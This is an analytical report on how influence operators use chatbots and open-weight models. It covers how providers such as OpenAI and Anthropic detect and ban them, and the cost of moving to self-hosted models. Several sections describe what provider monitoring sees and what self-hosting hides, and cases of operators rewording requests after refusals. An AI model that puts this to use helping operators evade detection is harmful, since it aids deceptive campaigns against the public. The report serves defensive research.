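# Influence operators' move to open-weight and self-hosted language models

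## Influence operations, open-weight models and self-hosting

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The people who run these operations, called operators, now do much of their writing with language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run these chatbots can review what customers type and close the accounts of operators they catch. But developers also publish many models as files that anyone can download. An operator can run one of these models on a private machine, as the Russian website network CopyCop has done, where the chatbot companies can't monitor its use.

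### Who runs an influence operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive effort to influence an audience's opinions, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. The effort may aim to persuade people, to stir up those who already agree, or to distract people from an awkward story. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said in PolitiFact's *How Iran conducts influence operations* that Iran's content is biased and covertly placed but "rarely wholly invented". *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires false or knowingly distorted information and an intention to do harm. The broader definition suits this subject better because a campaign can publish accurate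 but slanted articles under invented bylines, and a fact-checker would find no false claims in them.

State bodies run many of the known operations. For China, Hanhijärvi named the army, the Ministry of State Security and the Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which direct a large network of companies, influencers and other individuals. Russia has used its military intelligence service, the GRU, and the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg "troll farm" whose staff posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists.

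Contractors are a second source. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seems to have used generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A podcast from Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, described a GoLaxy system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas (invented people with names and histories). Marketing firms also sell this kind of work, and they have many legitimate reasons to hold an account with an AI company.

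Operations can also target the operator's own country. In 2021, Twitter removed a campaign that supported the Tanzanian government and had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts.

### What operators use a language model for

Much of the work in influence operations is ordinary office work. Mediafax's Romanian article *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* covers a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It describes how a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova gave Claude news stories, poll figures and opposition politicians' posts from Romania and Moldova, and had it write Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti. One employee could produce what would normally take a team. Other sites then repeated the stories, so a reader might see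 the same claim in several places and think it had been independently confirmed.

The Sputnik case is borderline under the definition of an influence operation, since Sputnik is openly a Russian state outlet and the deception lies mostly in the republishing. Ziarul de Gardă's *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit inteligența artificială* reported that Anthropic's own definition covers attempts to distort public debate as well as to deceive. The scale is also uncertain. One post that Anthropic traced to Claude had about 2,090 views, and the company could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through its model.

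Operators also commonly use language models for editing. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an Iran-based operation that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026. The operation invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles under their names in online publications around the world. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper. The operation used ChatGPT to revise the articles' English.

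Operators also use language models for translation and for paperwork that the public never sees. Townhall's *The Mullahs Have a New Weapon, and It Is Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion column openly hostile to the Iranian government, listed Anthropic's findings on three Iranian operations. The operators used Claude to turn government bulletins into material in six languages, with plans for 20, and to write campaign plans, manuals, posting schedules and planning documents for ministries.

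Influence operators have long posted short comments in the voice of ordinary citizens. They used to paste the same text from many accounts, and the repetition often exposed them, but a language model can word every comment differently.

### Whose machine runs the model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

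A user of a monitored model never receives its parameters, but sends prompts to a provider that runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The provider can log and review both, and can ban the account. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the operator owns or rents, so its developer sees no prompts or outputs.

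An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, while a self-hosted model is one that users run on hardware they control. People often treat the two terms as interchangeable, which causes much of the confusion about influence operations. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, either through the developer's own chatbot or through a third-party host, a company that runs the models for paying customers and may or may not check what those customers do. So an investigator who finds that a campaign used an open-weight model still doesn't know whether anyone could have monitored its use.

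| How the operator uses the model | Whose machines run it | Who can review prompts and outputs | What a banned operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its provider | The provider's | The provider | Open a new account or change models |
| Open-weight model, through its developer's service | The developer's | The developer | Download the same model and carry on |
| Open-weight model, through a third-party host | The host's | The host, but not the developer | Change hosts or download the model |
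| Open-weight model, self-hosted | The operator's, owned or rented | In normal use, only the operator | No model account exists to ban |

Open weights also let the operator change the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, shifts its style or behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of building a model. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service and can watch how customers use it, but nobody can monitor it this way on a downloaded model. In an early public demonstration in 2022, a researcher fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. The researcher then used the resulting model, "GPT-4chan", to post more than 30,000 messages there in three days. Other AI researchers condemned this in an open letter, but there was no provider account to close.

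An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it refuses few or no requests. Refusals and monitoring are separate obstacles, and an operator may care about only one of them. A third-party host could serve an uncensored model and still record every prompt. Running an unaltered model on a private machine avoids that monitoring, but the model may still refuse some requests.

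### Actors, behaviour and content

Researchers commonly analyse influence operations using the scheme in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and conceals it. Behaviour means the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts or paid engagement. Content is what the posts and articles say. Alexandre Alaphilippe later added a D for distribution, and EU DisinfoLab's glossary (2023) lists the scheme as ABCDE.

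One of François's examples shows that an operation's content, coordination and actor can be identified at very different times. On September 11, 2014, Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana, supported by videos and a website. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. The coordination between the accounts was discovered later, and platforms and the US government confirmed only some years after that that the Internet Research Agency was responsible.

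Different institutions also watch different parts of an influence operation. In François's account, US public debate had concentrated on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting on how the accounts behaved, not what they posted. An operator who moves from a monitored model to a self-hosted one stops the model's provider from seeing content as it is produced. But the operator's accounts still have to act on a distribution platform, a social network or other service where the material reaches people, and that platform can still observe their behaviour.

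### The Breakout Scale

The usual measure of how far an operation has spread is the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) set out in *The Breakout Scale*. An operation plants its material at an "insertion point". A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the material into a new community.

1. The operation stays on one platform, inside the community where it began. In 2017 a Polish operation on Twitter produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was back to zero within a couple of hours.
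2. It breaks out on one platform, or it posts on several and breaks out on none. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but the only reactions came from the network itself.
3. It breaks out on several platforms without reaching the mainstream press, as the QAnon conspiracy theory did at first.
4. Mainstream media repeat it. In January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in a story about Starbucks and refugees.
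5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. The emails that the GRU stole from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 reached this level when the committee's chair resigned.

An operation's rating on the scale can rise or fall over time. The scale doesn't directly measure whether anyone changed their mind. Nimmo chose to measure spread because researchers watching a live operation can rarely measure opinion and often don't know what the operator wanted. For example, in May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and perhaps 60 to the other, and nobody got hurt. The operation worked if the aim was to get Americans onto the street from 5,500 miles away, but failed if the aim was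 to start a riot.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argued that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but is less suited to those that don't. A chatbot that targeted a few hundred people in private messages would score very low, no matter how persuasive it was.

### What researchers expected in 2023

Goldstein and colleagues published their forecast of how language models would affect influence operations in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. They came from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, and drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021. They expected cheaper text to bring in more actors and to favour contractors. They also expected larger campaigns, new tactics such as one-to-one chatbots, and content that was more persuasive and harder to spot. It looked easy for a model to pay for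 itself. Even if only one output in five was usable, it would do so as long as a person could read five posts in the time it took to write one.

Their argument about open models was more conditional. In 2022 the largest fully public model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones, and the most capable models were either private or behind services that could monitor their users. Fine-tuning might close much of the gap on narrow tasks, and any state and many firms could afford it. If providers tightened their rules, propagandists could "simply gravitate" to models with looser ones. Strict rules would work only if most providers adopted them, and each provider had a commercial reason not to. Even so, they thought restrictions could hinder operators somewhat as long as the best monitored models stayed clearly ahead of the best open ones.

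They listed four points at which someone could intervene:

- Model design and construction. Developers could try to build models whose output is easier to detect, and governments could control access to training data or chips.
- Model access. Providers could restrict who uses a model and for what, agree on norms about release, and guard against theft.
- Content dissemination. Platforms and AI companies could compare suspicious posts with stored outputs, or platforms could demand proof that a user is human.
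- Belief formation. Schools and other institutions could teach media literacy, and developers could offer tools that help readers judge what they see.

Self-hosting weakens the second point most. The authors conceded that new release norms would probably not keep propagandists from using models that were already public. Self-hosting also weakens the third, because a platform can't ask a provider to search its records for text the provider never handled. The authors judged that no measure was at once feasible, highly effective and free of serious side effects. They explicitly left open whether restrictions deter operators at all and, if so, whether those operators could switch to open models without losing capability.

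### How the field sees it now

Renée DiResta, one of the 2023 authors, argued in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains doubtful whether the campaigns move public opinion. The forecast about production has therefore held up better than the fear about persuasion. Her opening examples are the former Sputnik Moldova editor and Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Both cases involve a monitored model, more than three years after the forecast that operators could move away from such models.

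Providers' reports of operators still using their models are evidence against a general move to self-hosting, but they don't rule it out, because providers can only report the operators who stayed. Operators may also use both hosted and self-hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that operators may use different models at different points in their work, and gave a Chinese operator as an example. The choice of model probably also depends on the operator's country. According to Hanhijärvi, China-linked operators can draw on strong domestic AI, while Russia-linked ones rely on tools available on the open market, a phrase that covers both monitored chatbots and downloadable models.

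This section covers how far operators have actually moved from monitored models to open-weight and self-hosted ones, who can still detect the campaigns of those that have moved, and from what traces. It also covers how much enforcement by model providers still achieves if a banned operator can switch to another tool instead of giving up, which researchers call displacement.

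## What a model provider can see, and what a local model hides

A social network usually sees an influence operation only when the posts are circulating. A model provider may see it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing the material, as Anthropic explained in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Once the operation goes live, the provider can follow it only through public posts, outside researchers and other companies' data.

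### How an investigation starts

Providers have far too many customers to read their conversations by hand, so software makes the first selection. In *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, Myers described a centre that OpenAI opened on October 29, 2026, where staff examined ChatGPT prompts that an automated system had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that look for signs of a violation, and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google says it uses classifiers and protections inside the model for Gemini, and disables malicious accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also drew on work for hacked organisations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

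These descriptions are short, probably in part because a detailed one would help operators avoid detection. Case reports are more informative. Anthropic's detection systems and investigations found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Tips led it to the other two. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner pointed to a Russian media operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned of an operator in Kenya who kept returning to ChatGPT. A lead from Meta also started one of the investigations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

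### Accounts, connections and working hours

An investigator can start with the account's phone number, payment details, network addresses and hours of use. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so operators in those countries use VPNs, services that hide a user's location by replacing their network address with the service's own. Using a VPN doesn't prove that an account belongs to an influence operator, since many ordinary customers use one too.

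The language of the prompts is harder to disguise. OpenAI banned accounts that wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China and unusual in Hong Kong. The users in OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) prompted in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland business hours. Working hours alone are weak evidence of location, because Singapore and Taiwan share that time zone.

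Three Iranian operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register, but their operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

Investigators also look for links between accounts, which may share no connection data. In late 2025, ChatGPT users in several countries were defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some accounts wrote articles, and others wrote comments on those articles. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate similar instructions, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. The two users were far apart, possibly on different continents, but were plainly working on the same job.

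### Why one request looks harmless

Press officers, students and shopkeepers ask chatbots every day to translate articles or write several comments on a news story. The text of a request doesn't show whether the comments will appear under one real name or several invented ones, and a provider that blocked all such requests would stop a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI (2025) therefore said it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

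The Kenyan operator's case shows how little a single request may reveal. The operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise. They used the same template to advertise retail brands.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group that asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and the comic strips drew on genuine local reporting. But the users prompted in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans of various backgrounds and supplied X accounts that looked fake. It is especially hard to take the electricity comments as ordinary complaints because the users also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, one of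 which covered building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity to hide the coordination from Facebook.

Internal paperwork of this kind is often the best evidence of intent, and operators share it to get help with dull office work. Each of the two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on internal reporting. In the Russian case, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less to generate fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that using this shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports named the Social Research Center, a front organisation whose local staff in Latin America seem not to have known whom they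 were working for.

Such reports are much less reliable about results. CNA reported in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims. Subordinates have good reason to exaggerate to their bosses, so investigators need to check the reports against what happened in public.

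### Matching outputs to public posts

A provider can have the text as the model first produced it and the time it was produced, which no outside researcher has. Investigators search for that text on public websites and social networks. The time helps show whether the customer used the chatbot before the article was published, since a customer might also paste in an already published article. In the Rudnev case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on October 26, 2025, and it appeared the next day under the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist.

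The search can still find an article that has been lightly edited. Another Russian operator published an article on a Ghanaian news site after someone removed the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The edit left a garbled sentence, but OpenAI still recognised the article.

Matching can also lead investigators to material that the model did not produce. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with promotional posts on five platforms. The operators had generated the posts with ChatGPT, prompting it in Russian and telling it to hide any linguistic sign of that. The posts advertised the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. OpenAI's models had produced none of the site's articles,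 so the investigators would have had no way to find the institute if the operators had written the advertisements themselves.

A model provider can't always trace an operation's output to where it was published. Anthropic found videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok that matched the output of a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, but it couldn't identify the specific channels that had published the full output.

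### Refusal, ban and referral

A model may refuse a request long before anyone investigates the account. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead. A company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation in Malaysia met several refusals and negotiated milder wording. Refusals don't always stop the campaign. A user linked to Chinese police asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign, was refused, and later returned with a status report on it.

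When the investigators are confident enough, the provider bans the accounts and sometimes the whole organisation behind them. It then adapts its detection to the operator's habits, because many operators come back. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier. The operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

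Finally, the provider shares what it knows. Anthropic gives other companies indicators such as web domains and account names, which a social network can use to look for the rest of the operation. Business Today reported in *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* that OpenAI told the relevant authorities about its two October 2026 cases.

### Operation "Fish Food"

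Rybar, Russian for "fisherman", is a pro-Kremlin media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the network, in a case it named operation "Fish Food". The users typically prompted in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Rybar published some of the text under its own name, as open propaganda.

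The main user also asked for batches of short comments in English. One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since all the tweets came from one prompt, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI did. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the difference is so large that the conclusion seems fair.

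Similarly, four Telegram accounts posted four comments from a single batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two, as if their writers had come across each other's views. On another occasion, the user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that independent researchers had linked to Rybar, and asked for comments on it. Three Telegram channels posted three of the comments with links to the article.

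The user's other requests make it difficult to see all this as just the work of an eager media outlet and its supporters. One was to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including management of X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another was to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

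OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these proposals. It also couldn't confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them, as The Record reported in *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*. Those accounts sometimes posted material that ChatGPT hadn't written, so they may have had other sources.

### What would remain if Rybar had used its own model

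If the same user had run an open-weight model on a private machine, investigators could still have found:

- the six tweets and the Telegram posts, with their dates, view counts and follower counts
- the Telegram posts that quoted each other, and the links to REST Media
- the material that Rybar published under its own name
- whatever X and Telegram themselves record about the people who log in to those accounts

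They would have lost:

- the Russian prompts behind the English and Spanish text
- the record showing that one prompt produced all seven tweets, including the seventh, which OpenAI did not report finding online
- the ChatGPT accounts that connected Rybar's own posts to accounts that claimed no link with it
- the list of services, the election proposal and the budget, unless someone leaked them

An outside researcher would have seen six differently worded tweets from six accounts, a pattern that real people with similar opinions also produce. The researcher might well have suspected coordination, but would have had much less evidence for it and no sign of the plans for Africa.

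Other operations leave more public evidence. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. It hosted all the sites behind a single deployment, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. This evidence comes from the websites, so it would probably exist whichever model wrote the articles.

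Operators can also keep only part of their work on a private machine. If they write the posts locally but use ChatGPT for their progress reports, the provider doesn't see the propaganda but may still learn what the operation is for.

### Who can see what under five arrangements

A developer API lets a customer's software send requests to a model automatically. The table compares it with an ordinary chatbot and three ways of using an open-weight model.

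| Arrangement | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who can see payment | Who can see the network address | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The provider | The provider and payment company; free accounts leave no payment record | The provider, though often only a VPN's address | The provider |
| Developer API | The provider, and any reseller or app in between | The provider, but the payer may be a reseller or the victim of a stolen key | The provider, though it may be the address of a server or reseller | The provider or the reseller |
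| Third-party host | The host, if it keeps or reviews them | The host and payment company | The host | The host |
| Rented server | In normal use, only the operator | The server company and payment company | The server company | The server company |
| Own hardware | Only the operator | The hardware seller, once | The internet provider sees a connection but no prompts | No company; police could seize the machine |

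The provider's position is weaker than the API row suggests. The Bangladeshi operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time from Claude. Software can learn to recognise such regular batches, but payment and connection details may lead to the wrong person. In a cybercrime case, attackers used one stolen API key for about three weeks, so the account records pointed to a victim. Anthropic also found influence operators reaching Claude through services that masked their network addresses.

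A server company physically controls the machine and could in principle inspect it. It doesn't ordinarily check what its customers' software is doing, so a propaganda model on a rented server may look like any other heavy computing job.

### Data that providers don't keep

Investigators can find a pattern across months of requests only if the provider has kept those requests. Some business customers have contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic under which, with some exceptions, the company doesn't store their prompts and outputs after returning an answer. Law firms, hospitals and banks have reason to want this because they handle confidential information. Automated checks can still run while the model handles a request, but if nothing is stored, an investigator who receives a tip in June can't read what the customer asked for in March.

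Consumer accounts raise a milder version of the same problem. Since October 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers to choose whether it may train its models on their chats. It keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree, and for less time if they decline. Keeping all chats longer would help investigators, but the company would also hold the private conversations of millions of innocent customers for longer.

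People also object to the companies' role as judges. A critic quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, complained that they make value judgments "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Providers can reply that they act on conduct, such as fake accounts and hidden sponsors, not opinions. That reply is easier to accept when investigators can see a whole campaign than when a classifier has flagged one batch of 50 tweets about electricity prices.

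## What it costs to run propaganda on a local model

An operator who loses an account with a model provider can open another one or switch to a model on a private machine. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how often the provider bans accounts and how much worse the private model writes. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the costs of both options, but only for writing short social media posts. Running the fake accounts that publish the posts may well cost more.

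### Musser's cost model

A person who earns an hourly wage *w* and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w/L* per post. At the wages and workloads journalists had reported from Russian troll farms, that came to $0.44 on average.

If a language model writes the drafts, the person only has to prompt it and review what comes back. Musser assumed this goes *α* times faster than writing, so reviewing a draft costs *w/(αL)*, and running the model adds a small amount, *IC*. Only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average to get one post:

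cost per usable post = (*w/(αL)* + *IC*) / *p*

| Variable | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Russian job advertisements and press reports, 2014 to 2022 |
| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | The same reports |
| *α* | How much faster review is than writing | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers using AI |
| *IC* | Cost of generating a draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | 2023 prices, with a margin for self-hosting |
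| *P* | Cost of each detection | Half an hour's to two hours' wages | Musser's own, fairly generous guess |
| *λ* | Chance of detection per draft | Varied | |
| *p* | Share of usable drafts | Varied | |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a language model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. That threshold is low, given that in an earlier experiment Musser cites, only two of the 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, missed the intended point.

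A model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time would save about $3 million over ten million posts, roughly two thirds of the writing cost. The interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million because wages and working speeds are so uncertain. Ten million posts is a realistic volume for a state. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

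Monitoring raises the expected cost of each draft by the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught. If human writers were the only alternative, a provider would have to catch about 4% of drafts before a propagandist gave up a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time. But an operator who can download a slightly worse model will switch at a much lower detection rate, so monitoring can add no more to that operator's costs than the extra cost of using the worse model. Musser put this maximum at under $250,000 over ten million posts if the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the monitored one. Monitoring imposes that maximum once the detection rate reaches around 0.2% per draft.

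Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher maximum of $740,000, for a case where 75% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 70% of the open-weight model's are. That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, which at the average inputs gives a difference of only about $96,000 between those two models over ten million posts, so the lower estimate seems safer.

A private model has set-up costs that a small campaign may not recover. Musser assumed it would cost $600 to fine-tune an open-weight model until 85% of its drafts were usable. Compared with using an equally good monitored model with a 0.1% detection rate, the $600 paid off only after about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million paid off only above roughly 410 million posts, close to the 448 million that one study attributed to the whole Chinese government in a year.

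### A worked example

Musser's formula is easier to use with the wage, writing speed and review speed combined into one review cost:

cost per usable post = (generation + review) / share of drafts accepted

As an illustration, suppose it costs $0.25 to review a draft and almost nothing to generate one. If the operator accepts 80% of a monitored model's drafts, each usable post costs $0.25 / 0.8, or about $0.31. If the operator accepts only 60% of a local model's drafts, each usable post costs about $0.42. The local model costs about ten cents more per post, entirely because staff review more drafts that they reject.

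If each ban costs $50 to repair, switching to a local model saves money only when bans come more often than about once every 480 posts ($50 divided by the $0.104 difference per post), even without counting hardware costs. An operator who loses an account every 1,000 posts would spend less by not switching.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Extra cost of a local post | Leaving pays if bans come more often than every |
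|---|---|---|
| No change | $0.104 | 480 posts |
| Hardware adds $0.05 a post | $0.154 | 324 posts |
| The operator accepts 75% of local drafts | $0.021 | 2,400 posts |
| Each ban costs $6.84, Musser's average | $0.104 | 66 posts |
| Each ban costs $10,000 | $0.104 | 96,000 posts |
| Software reviews drafts, so each costs $0.001 in all | $0.0004 | 120,000 posts |

The cost of a ban is probably the hardest input to estimate. A new account may need only an email address and a phone number, and the Bangladeshi operator who went through 29 Claude accounts evidently didn't find replacements too expensive. But if the provider's report or its warnings to social networks also cost the operator a set of websites and aged accounts, the loss is far more than $50. Musser counted only the staff time needed to get back in, so the 2023 analysis may understate how strongly monitoring pushes operators towards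 private models. (Some of that exposure would happen anyway, since social networks and outside researchers also find campaigns.)

Refusals also raise the monitored model's cost per usable draft. If refusals and watered-down wording cut the share of its drafts that the operator can use from 80% to 60%, the local model is no more expensive, excluding hardware, even if the operator is never banned.

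### Prices and hardware in late 2026

Generating text was already the smallest cost in Musser's analysis, and it has fallen a lot since. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly model ranking on a Chinese technology site, listed prices at the end of November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With a 500-token instruction, one post would cost about $0.0014, compared with about $0.0001 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $0.0056 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens, but even ten times these amounts would be well below $0.25.

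In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and prices can change at very different rates on different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

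These price declines hardly matter any more for short posts. A 13-fold fall in the Kimi price would save about a tenth of a cent on a post that costs 31 cents. Falling prices also don't clearly favour leaving the frontier companies' models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) pointed out that those models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, and gave this as one reason why open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to.

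The hardware needed depends almost entirely on the size of the model. Language models run mostly on GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. A model with up to about 30 billion parameters can run on a high-end home computer. The largest open-weight models need far more. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that the files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, with more for heavy traffic. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described such a model as open but one that most people who have it cannot run.

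Rental prices vary by chip and contract, so assume one data-centre GPU costs $3 an hour. Running it for a 30-day month costs $2,160, or about $0.22 a post for an operator who publishes 10,000 posts. Renting it only for the time needed to generate them would cost far less. If the operator uses 60% of drafts, 10,000 posts take about 16,700 drafts, or 670,000 tokens. A small model that writes 50 tokens a second would finish in under four hours, for about $11. Running eight GPUs all month at the same rate would cost $17,280, or $1.73 a post, about four times Musser's figure for human writers.

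For short posts, an operator's realistic options are often a small model on a private machine or a large open-weight model run by a third-party host, which charges only for the tokens used.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

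The gap is wider on other measures. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may have trained on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is perhaps the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. In November, Tom's Hardware reported estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). On the index it used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

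An 18-point gap and a 93-day gap between open-weight and closed models can both be correct. When a company releases a much stronger closed model, the difference in points widens at once, but an open-weight model may still match the best closed model from three months earlier. A propagandist who was satisfied with that older model is no worse off.

Most of these comparisons use the largest open-weight models, which few operators could host themselves. In Mozilla's figures, reported by Tom's Hardware in September, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models for a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, an operator with a good gaming computer can run a model close to the best of late 2025. In the 2023 examples, Musser assumed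 that 85% of posts from GPT-3.5 were usable and treated GPT-4 as perfect. Both models are much older than the best of late 2025.

### Why short posts need less capability

A reviewer can judge a two-sentence comment in seconds, but a long report takes much longer to check, so each rejected draft is expensive. If reviewing a draft costs $20 instead of $0.25, then at the same acceptance rates of 80% and 60%, each accepted report costs $25 from the monitored model and $33 from the local one. At $50 per ban, switching to the local model would save money only if the operator were banned more than once every six reports. This may be part of why operators use ChatGPT or Claude for planning documents and progress reports.

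Agent work, in which a model carries out a long series of steps by itself, widens the gap because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 95%. Few operators would notice the difference on a one-step task such as writing a comment. On a 20-step task where any mistake spoils the result, the first model succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%. Research has a similar problem, since a wrong date found early can end up in everything written afterwards.

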